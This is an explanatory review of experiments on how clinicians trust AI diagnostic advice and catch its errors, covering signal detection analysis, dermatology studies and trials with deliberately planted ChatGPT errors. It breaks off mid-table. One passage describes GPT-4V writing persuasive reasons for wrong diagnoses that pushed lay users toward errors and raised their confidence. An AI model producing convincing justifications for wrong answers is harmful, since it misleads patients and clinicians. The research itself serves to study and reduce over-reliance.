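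Participants seem to have noticed something wrong before the feedback gave them reason to doubt the AI. Each participant saw one of two sets of vignettes, both of which began with four correct recommendations followed by a wrong one. In one set, average trust fell from 5.38 at the fourth vignette to 3.56 at the fifth, but 16 of the 34 participants who saw that set still accepted the wrong recommendation.

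Some of the drop in trust may be due to the cases rather than the advice. Each vignette came with only right advice or only wrong advice, so the researchers couldn't compare trust in right and wrong advice for the same patient.

### Sensitivity and the criterion for rejection

Clinicians can miss AI errors because they can't tell wrong advice from right, or because they need a lot of evidence before they reject any advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying how people detect AI errors with signal detection theory, which separates these two causes.

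The theory assumes that each recommendation seems wrong to the clinician to some degree. This impression varies from case to case but is stronger on average when the advice is wrong. She rejects the advice if the impression exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right advice, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of her cut-off from the midpoint between those averages.

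Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. If *H* is the error detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) is 0, and 16.5% of it lies below −0.98, so z(0.165) is about −0.98. For the 68 participants together, *d′* is therefore 0 − (−0.98) = 0.98, and *c* is −(0 − 0.98) / 2 = 0.49.

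A *d′* of 0 would mean that participants couldn't tell wrong advice from right. A *d′* of 0.98 means that, shown one right and one wrong recommendation side by side, they would have picked out the wrong one about 75% of the time. The positive criterion means they leaned towards accepting advice. By the same calculation, Gaube's radiologists, who also rejected half of the wrong advice but only about 10% of the right advice, had a *d′* of about 1.3. The ICU physicians who faced extreme doses in Festor's simulation had a *d′* of about 1.5 and a criterion of about −0.2, a slight lean towards rejecting.

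The lean towards accepting explains only a small part of the mistakes in the vignettes. With the same sensitivity but no lean (a criterion of 0), participants would have rejected about 69% of the wrong advice but also 31% of the right advice, making the right decision about 69% of the time instead of 66%. To do much better, they would have needed to be better at telling right advice from wrong.

Leaning towards accepting advice can also be sensible. The participants' cut-off would have won the most points with an AI that was right about 62% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, a clinician equally good at telling right advice from wrong would maximize her points with a cut-off that rejected only about 4% of the wrong advice. If she rejected more, the extra false alarms would lose her more points than she gained from the extra errors she caught. In medicine, however, missing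 an error can do far more harm than rejecting good advice, which is a reason to reject more often than would win the most points.

These figures are approximate because they pool the decisions of 68 people. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only when people have similar sensitivity and criteria. If one nurse rejects 84% of wrong advice and 50% of correct advice, and another rejects 50% and 16%, each has a *d′* of about 1. But their pooled rates of 67% and 33% give a *d′* of only 0.88. The participants' typical sensitivity may therefore have been somewhat higher than 0.98.

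### From lower trust to rejection

Trust can fall without changing a decision, because trust varies by degrees while a clinician either accepts advice or rejects it. For a nurse judging a fairly easy case midway through the experiment, the researchers' model predicts an average trust of about 4.80 out of 7 in right advice and 4.02 in wrong advice. A nurse who rejected any recommendation she trusted less than 4 would still accept wrong advice if the error lowered her trust from 5.5 to 4.7, but would reject it if the error lowered her trust from 4.5 to 3.7.

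As with the radiologists' quality ratings, the lower average might instead come entirely from participants who rejected the wrong advice, while those who accepted it had no doubts. Choudhury and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it.

It matters which explanation is right, because if clinicians have doubts about the wrong advice they accept, a tool could collect trust ratings and prompt a second look when trust is low. If they have no doubts, the prompt would appear mostly when they were already going to reject the advice. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing participants' trust in the wrong advice they accepted with their trust in the right advice they accepted, but the published results don't include this comparison.

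A rough calculation suggests that the trust scores contained less information about errors than the decisions did. The drop of 0.77 points is about 0.42 standard deviations of the trust scores, whereas the decisions imply a separation of 0.98. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the model adjusted the first for other factors, such as case difficulty. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that participants' ratings revealed suspicions they didn't act on.

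The way the researchers measured trust may have contributed to this. A recommendation can be transparent and wrong, so the transparency rating may have blurred the difference. The question about acting on the advice was close to asking again for the decision participants had just given on the same screen, and some may have chosen trust ratings to match it.

### Self-confidence, experience and difficulty

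Participants also completed a self-confidence scale before the vignettes, but its items were about life in general, such as "I feel positive and energized about life." The scale didn't measure how sure they were of their judgement in each case, so it can't show whether they felt less certain when they accepted wrong advice.

Self-confidence had no clear relationship with average trust in the recommendations. Each extra point of self-confidence on the five-point scale went with 0.05 points more trust, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.44. But in an exploratory analysis, the gap between trust in right and wrong advice was 0.36 points wider for each extra point of self-confidence. The gap was also 0.70 points wider among participants with more than 10 years of experience, and 0.33 points narrower on cases participants found harder.

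If these patterns are real, experienced and self-confident clinicians are better at trusting AI selectively, rather than less trusting of it overall. That would fit the imaging experiments, in which more experienced readers were better at resisting wrong advice. But the researchers tested six such patterns among only 68 people, and they treat the results as ideas for further research. The analysis also covered only trust, so it doesn't show that self-confident participants rejected more of the wrong advice.

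Difficulty affected trust even when the advice was right. Participants trusted recommendations about 0.47 points less on cases they found harder, a drop more than half as large as the one for wrong advice. A low trust score might therefore reflect either an AI mistake or a hard case, so a reviewer who rechecked every recommendation with a low score would spend some time on sound advice.

Participants' general trust in AI, measured at the start, barely predicted their trust in individual recommendations. Their stated wish to use AI at work predicted it better, and each extra point on that five-point scale went with 0.39 points more trust. The exploratory analysis found no clear sign that participants who were keener to use AI were better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

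### Limits of the vignette experiment

The 68 participants are a weak basis for conclusions about doctors. Nearly 87% were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care, and the nine physicians are too few to analyse separately. Participants reported their own profession, and the researchers didn't check licences. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as its reference, and one physician approved them.

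The AI was also wrong slightly more than half the time, and participants learned after each case whether it had been right. A hospital would be unlikely to buy such an inaccurate tool, and clinicians using a better one wouldn't get this feedback after each case. Average trust declined over the 21 vignettes in one set but not in the other. The sets differed in their cases, the order of right and wrong advice, and whether there was a time limit, so the reason for the difference in trust can't be determined.

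Participants who saw the timed set had 45 seconds per vignette, and 50 decisions went unrecorded, which the researchers counted as rejections. Excluding these lowers the error detection rate to 48% and the false rejection rate to 13%, giving a *d′* of about 1.08 and a criterion of about 0.58. The missing answers therefore make little difference to sensitivity, but participants leaned slightly more towards accepting when they did answer.

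A more basic limitation is that no participant gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so a nurse who accepted a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake on her own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also applies signal detection to AI advice, but it calculates acceptance rates only for cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This isolates the effect of the advice, as RAIR and RSR do.

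### Autism assessments with right and wrong suggestions

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, collected a confidence rating for each case but no trust rating. They had 21 clinicians and trainees review the records of four real children and decide whether to refer each one for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, participants had help from ADIS, software that underlines descriptions of behaviour matching the official diagnostic criteria and suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it has found.

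The researchers deliberately included two children for whom the software's initial suggestion was wrong.

| | Right decisions, right suggestion | Right decisions, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training not completed | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| All participants | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

Leroy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with wrong suggestions to automation bias, especially among trainees. The difference between trainees and trained clinicians was statistically significant, but it depends heavily on four decisions by trainees. The overall drop in accuracy from 62.5% to 40.0% was not significant, and the 40.0% is based on ten decisions, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 74%.

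The two children may also have been harder to assess. For one of them, whom the researchers called River, participants made 2 right decisions out of 6 with the software and 3 out of 6 without it. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in River's notes stating that River had autism. Half of the participants without the software still got the case wrong, so a wrong decision about River doesn't show that a participant followed the software.

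On a scale from 0 to 2, participants' average confidence was 1.40 when the software's suggestion was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. Leroy and colleagues conclude that confidence did not correspond to accuracy, but they compared confidence with whether the software was right, not whether the clinician was, and a clinician who rejects a wrong suggestion has good reason to be confident.

If participants' confidence had averaged 1.5 when their own decision was right and 1.0 when it was wrong, it would have been quite informative. But given how often they were right, their average confidence would then have been about 1.31 with right suggestions and 1.20 with wrong ones. Ten decisions are too few to detect a drop of 0.11 reliably. The researchers would need to compare confidence in right and wrong decisions directly to find out whether participants were less confident when they were mistaken.

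The effect of having the software at all is more worrying, though also uncertain. Trainees were more confident with it than without it (an average of 1.15 versus 0.70) but less accurate (55% versus 65%). Trained clinicians' confidence was about the same either way. For all participants together, the rise in confidence fell just short of statistical significance, and the drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants still liked the software. Of the 21, 13 said they felt very confident using it, and only two disagreed.

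None of these ratings measures trust in a suggestion. A clinician may feel sure of her decision because the software agrees with her or because she has good reasons to overrule it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, likewise warns that confidence may stay the same even when trust changes.

### Ranking the answers of an AI that uses tools

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared trust with accuracy in their preprint *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*. An agentic AI can use tools, such as a medical literature search, while it works on a problem, and the one in this study showed users these steps. In June 2025, OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o generated answers to 315 cases, mostly from medical exams and textbooks. Three physicians reviewed the answers.

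The physicians first compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 and said whether they trusted the version with tools, which they did in 265 cases (84%). They then ranked the final answers of all three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. Another AI model checked whether each final answer contained the correct one.

Only 110 of the 315 answers from o3 with tools were right, so at least 155 of the 265 lines of reasoning that physicians preferred led to a wrong answer. Physicians most often trusted the reasoning because the AI cited literature or guidelines. Such citations let a physician check the evidence, but the published results don't show whether answers with citations were right more often. In 15 cases, physicians rejected the reasoning because the AI had misapplied evidence it had found.

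The rankings tracked accuracy better. The physicians ranked o3 with tools first in all but 5 of the cases it got right, and in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong (23.9%). The preprint calls those 49 cases over-reliance. But the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so a top ranking may have meant only that the answer was less bad than the others. A physician who would not have acted on any of the three would still have counted as over-reliant.

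The forced ranking also distorts the preprint's figure for undue distrust. The version without tools was not ranked first in 37 (52.9%) of the cases it got right, which the preprint calls aversion. But only one version could come first even when both were right, so some of that apparent distrust is just a preference between two right answers.

### Different measures of trust and over-reliance

The word "over-reliance" covers a different measurement in each of these studies.

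| Study | Measure of trust | Sign of over-reliance | Frequency when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | Average rating of trust, transparency and likelihood of acting | Accepting a wrong recommendation | 50% |
| Leroy and colleagues | None, only confidence in the decision | Wrong decision after a wrong suggestion | 60% |
| Yan and colleagues | Preferred reasoning and ranking of answers | Ranking a wrong answer first of three | 24% |

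The percentages therefore can't show which group of clinicians was most easily misled. In the autism study, a third of the decisions made without the software were also wrong, so some of the 60% would probably have been wrong anyway. In the preprint, the physicians ranked answers by preference but never made a decision about a patient, so we don't know whether they would have followed the answer they preferred. Only the vignette experiment pairs a trust rating with a decision to accept or reject the same advice.

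Researchers rarely analyse excessive and insufficient trust together, according to *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical decision support. In the autism study, trained clinicians made the wrong decision in 7 of the 16 cases where the software was right. Leroy and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have relied too much on their own judgement, but with so few cases the result could also be due to chance.

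## Skin disease diagnosis and the rejection of AI advice

In most of the imaging and vignette experiments, clinicians often followed wrong advice. Doctors in two large experiments on skin disease seemed to resist it, though resistance is only valuable if doctors still accept good advice. In one experiment, dermatologists kept most of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. In the other, primary care physicians became no less accurate when the AI was wrong.

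### Dermatologists who kept their answers

In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience each classified 24 images of skin lesions. They marked their answers on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's answer and could move the slider. The researchers told them, accurately, that the AI was correct about 80% of the time (19 of the 24 images). An answer counted as right if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. Anything in between counted as wrong.

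| First answer and AI's advice | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Both wrong | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists kept 487 of the 569 correct answers that the AI contradicted (an RSR of 85.6%), but they corrected only 139 of the 1,384 wrong answers that the AI's advice could have fixed (a RAIR of 10.0%).

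The dermatologists gained little from the AI because they so often kept their own answers. Their accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%, while the AI alone was right 79.2% of the time. Always following the AI would have removed the human check. But either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's advice was right in about 90% of cases, so choosing well between them could have produced better results than the AI alone. These percentages count all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

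The dermatologists didn't catch most of the AI's mistakes, either. When the AI was wrong, their final answer was right in 490 of 1,115 cases, an error detection rate of 44%. The RSR is much higher because it leaves out the 546 cases where the dermatologist's first answer was also wrong. Not all of those first answers agreed with the AI, because some were in the middle of the slider. The five images were also harder than the rest, because the researchers picked them at random without checking their difficulty.

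The dermatologists weren't clearly more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. They lost 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected 10.0% of their wrong answers after right advice. The scoring may explain this difference. If a lesion is malignant, a dermatologist who moves from 65 to 55 loses a right answer, while one who moves from 35 to 45 is still wrong. Küper and colleagues also measured how far the dermatologists moved the slider towards the advice, using the same formula as the intensive-care simulation. On average, they moved it about a tenth of the way, and only slightly further when the advice was right.

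Dermatologists resisted AI advice less in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* than in Küper's experiment, although the accuracy of the dermatologists (roughly 66%) and the AI (roughly 82%) was similar in both. Dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer 46% of the time.

Distrust may partly explain Küper's result. In a survey of Australian dermatologists, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. About 30% said that doctors should use an AI for diagnostic support only if it makes no more errors than the best dermatologist.

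Rejecting a tool's diagnosis can also be reasonable when the tool is useful. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* analysed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but its diagnosis matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. One possible reason is that its developers designed it to be cautious, so it might label a lesion a melanoma even if it estimated the chance of melanoma at only 5%. A dermatologist who rejects that label may still understand the tool well.

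### Trust and self-confidence among dermatologists

Küper and colleagues also had the dermatologists rate their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they were more likely to accept its corrections but also more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

Both relationships were weak. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% of the variation in RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The higher figures appear to be the unsquared correlations, 0.24 and −0.21. With 223 people, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are about 0.11 to 0.36 and −0.33 to −0.08. Trust ratings therefore helped slightly in predicting who was likely to be misled, but far too little to replace a test of error detection.

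Each additional point of trust was associated with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and an RSR about 7 points lower. A typical dermatologist had about six wrong answers that the AI could correct and two to three right answers that it could turn wrong. An extra point of trust would therefore add about 0.3 right answers over the 24 images and lose about 0.2, a small net gain. With a less accurate AI, the same trust could easily have done more harm than good.

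Self-confidence had a different pattern. Küper and colleagues inferred it from the slider, counting an answer as confident if it was within 20 points of either end. Confident dermatologists were more accurate and had a higher RSR, but their RAIR was not significantly different. The researchers conclude that confidence led dermatologists to dismiss advice only when they believed it was wrong.

That reading is generous, because the RAIR was already so low that confidence had little room to reduce it. The slider also creates part of the link between confidence and RSR, since a dermatologist who starts at 95 has to move 35 points before her right answer becomes wrong, while one who starts at 65 has to move only 5. Confidence had no detectable effect on the relationship between trust and reliance.

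More experienced dermatologists were more confident, trusted the AI less and were harder to mislead, but they were not significantly more accurate, with or without AI, so their resistance doesn't seem to have come from knowing more about these images. A general readiness to trust technology had the same effects as trust in the AI, and had them by increasing that trust. Interest in technology, a sense of control over it and enjoyment of demanding thinking had no detectable effect on trust or reliance.

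### Physicians and lay people with explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's diagnosis. Their preprint describes a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. They randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of help:

- the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence, with no explanation
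- the diagnosis with images of similar cases
- the diagnosis with a heat map
- the diagnosis with an explanation written by an LLM.

One model made the diagnosis, and the researchers instructed a second, OpenAI's GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images, to list reasons for it. The LLM therefore produced plausible reasons for wrong diagnoses too. When the first model mistook an irregular mole for a melanoma, for example, the LLM listed the mole's mismatched halves as a reason.

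The 623 lay participants judged whether 12 images showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole, and the AI was right for 10 of them. When the AI was right, its diagnosis raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with an LLM explanation and by 8.6 points without one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an LLM explanation and by 14.6 points without one. The explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases. Because the AI was usually right, the net effect was still positive. But if these effects stayed the same size, an AI with LLM explanations would make lay people less accurate than having no AI once its own accuracy fell below about 61%.

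When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations also weakened the match between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the explanations made users more confident in their wrong answers.

The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had a much harder task. They named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, and the AI was right for about 79% of them. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and wrong AI diagnoses had almost no effect on their accuracy.

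This finding is weaker than it appears because the physicians had few correct diagnoses for wrong AI advice to change. About half of them diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer, and this group would have seen roughly 190 wrong AI diagnoses. If they were right on 11.5% of those images, they started with only about 22 correct diagnoses. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The accuracy figures therefore can't show how often physicians caught the AI's errors.

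The physicians also made little use of good advice. With AI help, their first choice was right about a third of the time, so they put the right diagnosis first in at most about two-fifths of the cases where the AI suggested it. They may have partly accepted more of the advice, since the share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere on their list rose by 43.5 percentage points. Many physicians probably added the AI's suggestion below their own.

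### Explanations and confidence in physicians

The physicians' accuracy improved most when they saw the diagnosis without an explanation, while their confidence rose most with LLM explanations.

| Kind of help | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Gain in confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 2.8 |
| LLM explanation | 17.7 | 3.5 |

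The differences between the four kinds of help are not statistically significant. Accuracy was 8.1 points higher with the diagnosis alone than with the LLM explanation, but the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the diagnosis alone to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation. Still, the table doesn't support choosing an explanation on the grounds that it makes physicians feel surer.

However, LLM explanations made the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI, and Xu and colleagues found the benefit even when the AI was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) interprets this as physicians knowing better when to be confident and when to be cautious.

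That interpretation may go too far. The published p-value implies that the correlation of 0.49 was calculated from about 26 data points, so each point probably represents one physician. In that case, the correlation compares physicians with one another and doesn't show whether individual physicians felt less sure about the images they got wrong. With 26 people, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.13 to 0.74.

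After the task, the physicians rated their trust in the AI and how helpful the explanations were. Trust had a borderline positive association with accuracy (p = 0.051), and the explanation ratings had no detectable association with it (p = 0.27). The analysis combined right and wrong AI diagnoses, so it can't show whether either rating was related to catching errors.

Other research on explanations also shows larger effects on ratings than on decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with the same kind of AI without them. But as Küper and colleagues note, the explanations didn't further improve accuracy. A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, found that explanations improved balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage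 points. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions.

Few studies check whether AI explanations make diagnosis safer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected trust, and 24 of them reported an improvement. Only six studies measured safety. Two of those reported an improvement, two reported harm, and two found a mixed effect or none.

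### Expertise and the order of advice

Xu and colleagues propose that experts and novices use explanations differently. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the explanation with what she knows, so she can notice when it doesn't fit. A lay person may instead use the explanation to form an opinion. If it mentions an "irregular border", for example, he may look for one and see it in a harmless mole.

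This is plausible, but comparing physicians with lay people can't establish it, because the two groups had different tasks. The researchers therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more "deferential" than the physicians. They called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right.

Participants could be labelled deferential without deferring to the AI, simply because they didn't recognise a condition. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of recognising any given condition. She would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and would then usually be labelled deferential if she got any other image right. Deferential participants were also less accurate without AI, which the researchers take as a sign that the people who need help most are also the easiest to mislead. That may be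 true, but the labelling method would produce some of this pattern even if no one deferred to the AI.

The evidence on the order of advice has the same problem. Half of the participants saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, then reviewed their answer with the AI hidden. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this order made even physicians more deferential, especially with LLM explanations. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians among those given LLM explanations was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. But each of the eight combinations of help and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people.

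Final accuracy was about the same whether or not people saw the AI's diagnosis first, among both physicians and lay people. The order could still matter, because seeing the AI first might help people when it is right but harm them when it is wrong. The preprint's abstract reports worse outcomes for both groups when a wrong diagnosis came first.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This preserves an independent opinion, but it may also make doctors reluctant to abandon a wrong one. The dermatologists in Küper's study always answered first, and they then rejected nine out of ten useful corrections. The experiment didn't vary the order, so it can't show whether answering first made them less willing to change their answers.

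### Comparison with doctors who were misled

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), 50 general practitioners (GPs) diagnosed 10 skin lesions and chose what to do next, both before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. On the two lesions the AI got wrong, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% and correct management plans from 54% to 25%. The GPs must therefore have abandoned at least half of their correct diagnoses, compared with about one in seven for Küper's dermatologists.

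Expertise is a likely reason for the difference. About three-quarters of the GPs had less than five years of experience, and they rated their confidence in dermatology at 51.5 out of 100 on average. The few who resisted the wrong diagnoses were more confident in dermatology and more often used a dermatoscope, a magnifying device for examining skin. They didn't clearly differ from the others in their general readiness to trust new medical devices. However, only five GPs counted as resistant in their diagnoses, and the difference in confidence was barely significant (p = 0.049).

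Expertise and reading the image before seeing the AI's advice don't fully explain why some doctors reject wrong advice. Wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment, and Pesapane's radiologists often followed altered advice after making their own reading. Differences in the images, the plausibility of the errors and what the doctors believed about the AI probably matter too.

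The skin experiments are therefore consistent with the studies in which doctors were misled. Wrong advice also lowered the accuracy of the dermatologists in Küper's study by about 7 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by about 3. Both effects were larger for the GPs in Micocci's study, whose accuracy fell 24 points with wrong advice and rose about 14 with correct advice.

If these effects held for an AI that was right 80% of the time, the GPs would gain about 7 points overall and the dermatologists about 1, even though the GPs were much worse at resisting the AI's mistakes. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, similarly found that AI improved dermatologists' accuracy least and other clinicians' accuracy most.

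## Diagnosis with ChatGPT after AI training

Expertise seems to help doctors resist wrong advice, but it takes years to acquire. Hospitals could more quickly teach doctors AI literacy, which means knowing what AI tools can do, how to use them and how to check their answers. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran two randomised trials in Pakistan in which doctors already trained in AI literacy diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT. In both trials, the researchers planted errors in some of the advice.

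### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

The first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi's team, appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and later in *NEJM AI*. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case.

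Half of the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

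Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. A second score covered only the diagnosis the participant thought most likely.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
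| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but two groups of 22 can still differ by chance.

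Suppose, to use invented numbers, that experienced doctors score 90% with error-free advice and inexperienced ones 80%, and that the planted errors lower everyone's score by 14 points. If half of the doctors with error-free advice are experienced, that group averages 85%. If three-quarters of the doctors with flawed advice are experienced, that group averages 73.5%. The raw gap is only 11.5 points because the group with flawed advice has more experienced doctors, and a model that adjusts for experience would estimate the full 14-point effect. The trial's abstract doesn't list its adjustments, which may have covered differences between cases as well as between doctors. The trial's raw gap lies well within the interval for its adjusted gap, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used.

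Both gaps are averages over all six cases, so they understate the effect on the three flawed ones. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the adjusted gap in the flawed cases was about 28 points, and physicians offered flawed advice still scored about 62% for their top diagnosis in those cases. Some of these physicians never opened the recommendation and so had no error to catch, which means the 62% is not an error detection rate.

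### Limits of the evidence on training

In the first trial, planted ChatGPT errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points even though the physicians had taken 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Without it, they might have lost 25 points, in which case the training prevented almost half of the damage. They might also have lost the same 14, or even fewer if the training encouraged them to use ChatGPT more.

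To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to assign some physicians to training and others to none, then compare how often each group catches ChatGPT's errors and how often it rejects correct answers. They would need both rates because training could simply make physicians more suspicious of everything ChatGPT produces.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Qazi's team attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but some of the gap could be due to the absence of good advice. In another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to an LLM scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, nearly the same as the estimated gap in the flawed cases.

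So a physician who recognised a flawed recommendation, ignored it and worked the case out alone might still have scored far below a colleague who received a good recommendation. The trials' scores aren't directly comparable, but their similarity shows why a lower score is weak evidence that physicians deferred to the AI. Counting how often they repeated the planted error would measure deference more directly.

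The trial with conventional resources had no untrained group either, yet its abstract concludes that the results underscore the "critical need for AI education". Trained physicians did better with an LLM than without one, but the same might be true of untrained physicians. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so the training didn't ensure that they made full use of good advice.

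### A benchmark score and a traffic light

In June 2026, the Lahore group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues) reported a trial of a two-part warning cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received planted errors in three cases, and one group also saw the cue.

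At the top of the recommendation panel, the physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions. Below that, they saw a percentage and a coloured light for the particular recommendation. Three LLMs each rated their confidence that the recommendation was right, and the researchers averaged the ratings to produce both. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists the three planned models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also supplied the advice.

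- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above the benchmark but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. A standard warning about AI errors remained on the screen even then.

The physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval: 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be very small.

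The size of the gain also depends on the scoring, which gave much more weight to the top diagnosis than the first trial's registered scoring did. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, and each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earned 1. If physicians gave one finding for and one against each of their three diagnoses, a perfect answer earned 30 points, and the gain was equivalent to correcting a wrong top diagnosis in about one case in eight. The difference in scoring is one reason not to conclude that the cue recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

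The cued group saw the benchmark score and the light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The benchmark score is the same for every case, so only the light can help a physician decide which recommendation to reject, and only if it turns red more often for wrong advice than for right advice. The abstract doesn't report how often it turned red for each, or give physicians' scores separately for wrong and right advice. Some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting more right advice when the light was orange or green.

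Other evidence suggests that general reminders have little effect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial with medical students. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians were asked to judge whether an AI's list of possible diagnoses was reliable. They were no more accurate than a group that hadn't been asked, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. They had no information that could have corrected their estimate, whereas the traffic light at least gives a second opinion on each case.

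### Errors shared by the checking models

The traffic light can warn a physician about an error only if some of the checking models disagree with the advice. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 80% and its recommendation is wrong. The ratings below are invented, but the colours follow the registered rules.

| Checkers that share the error | Confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
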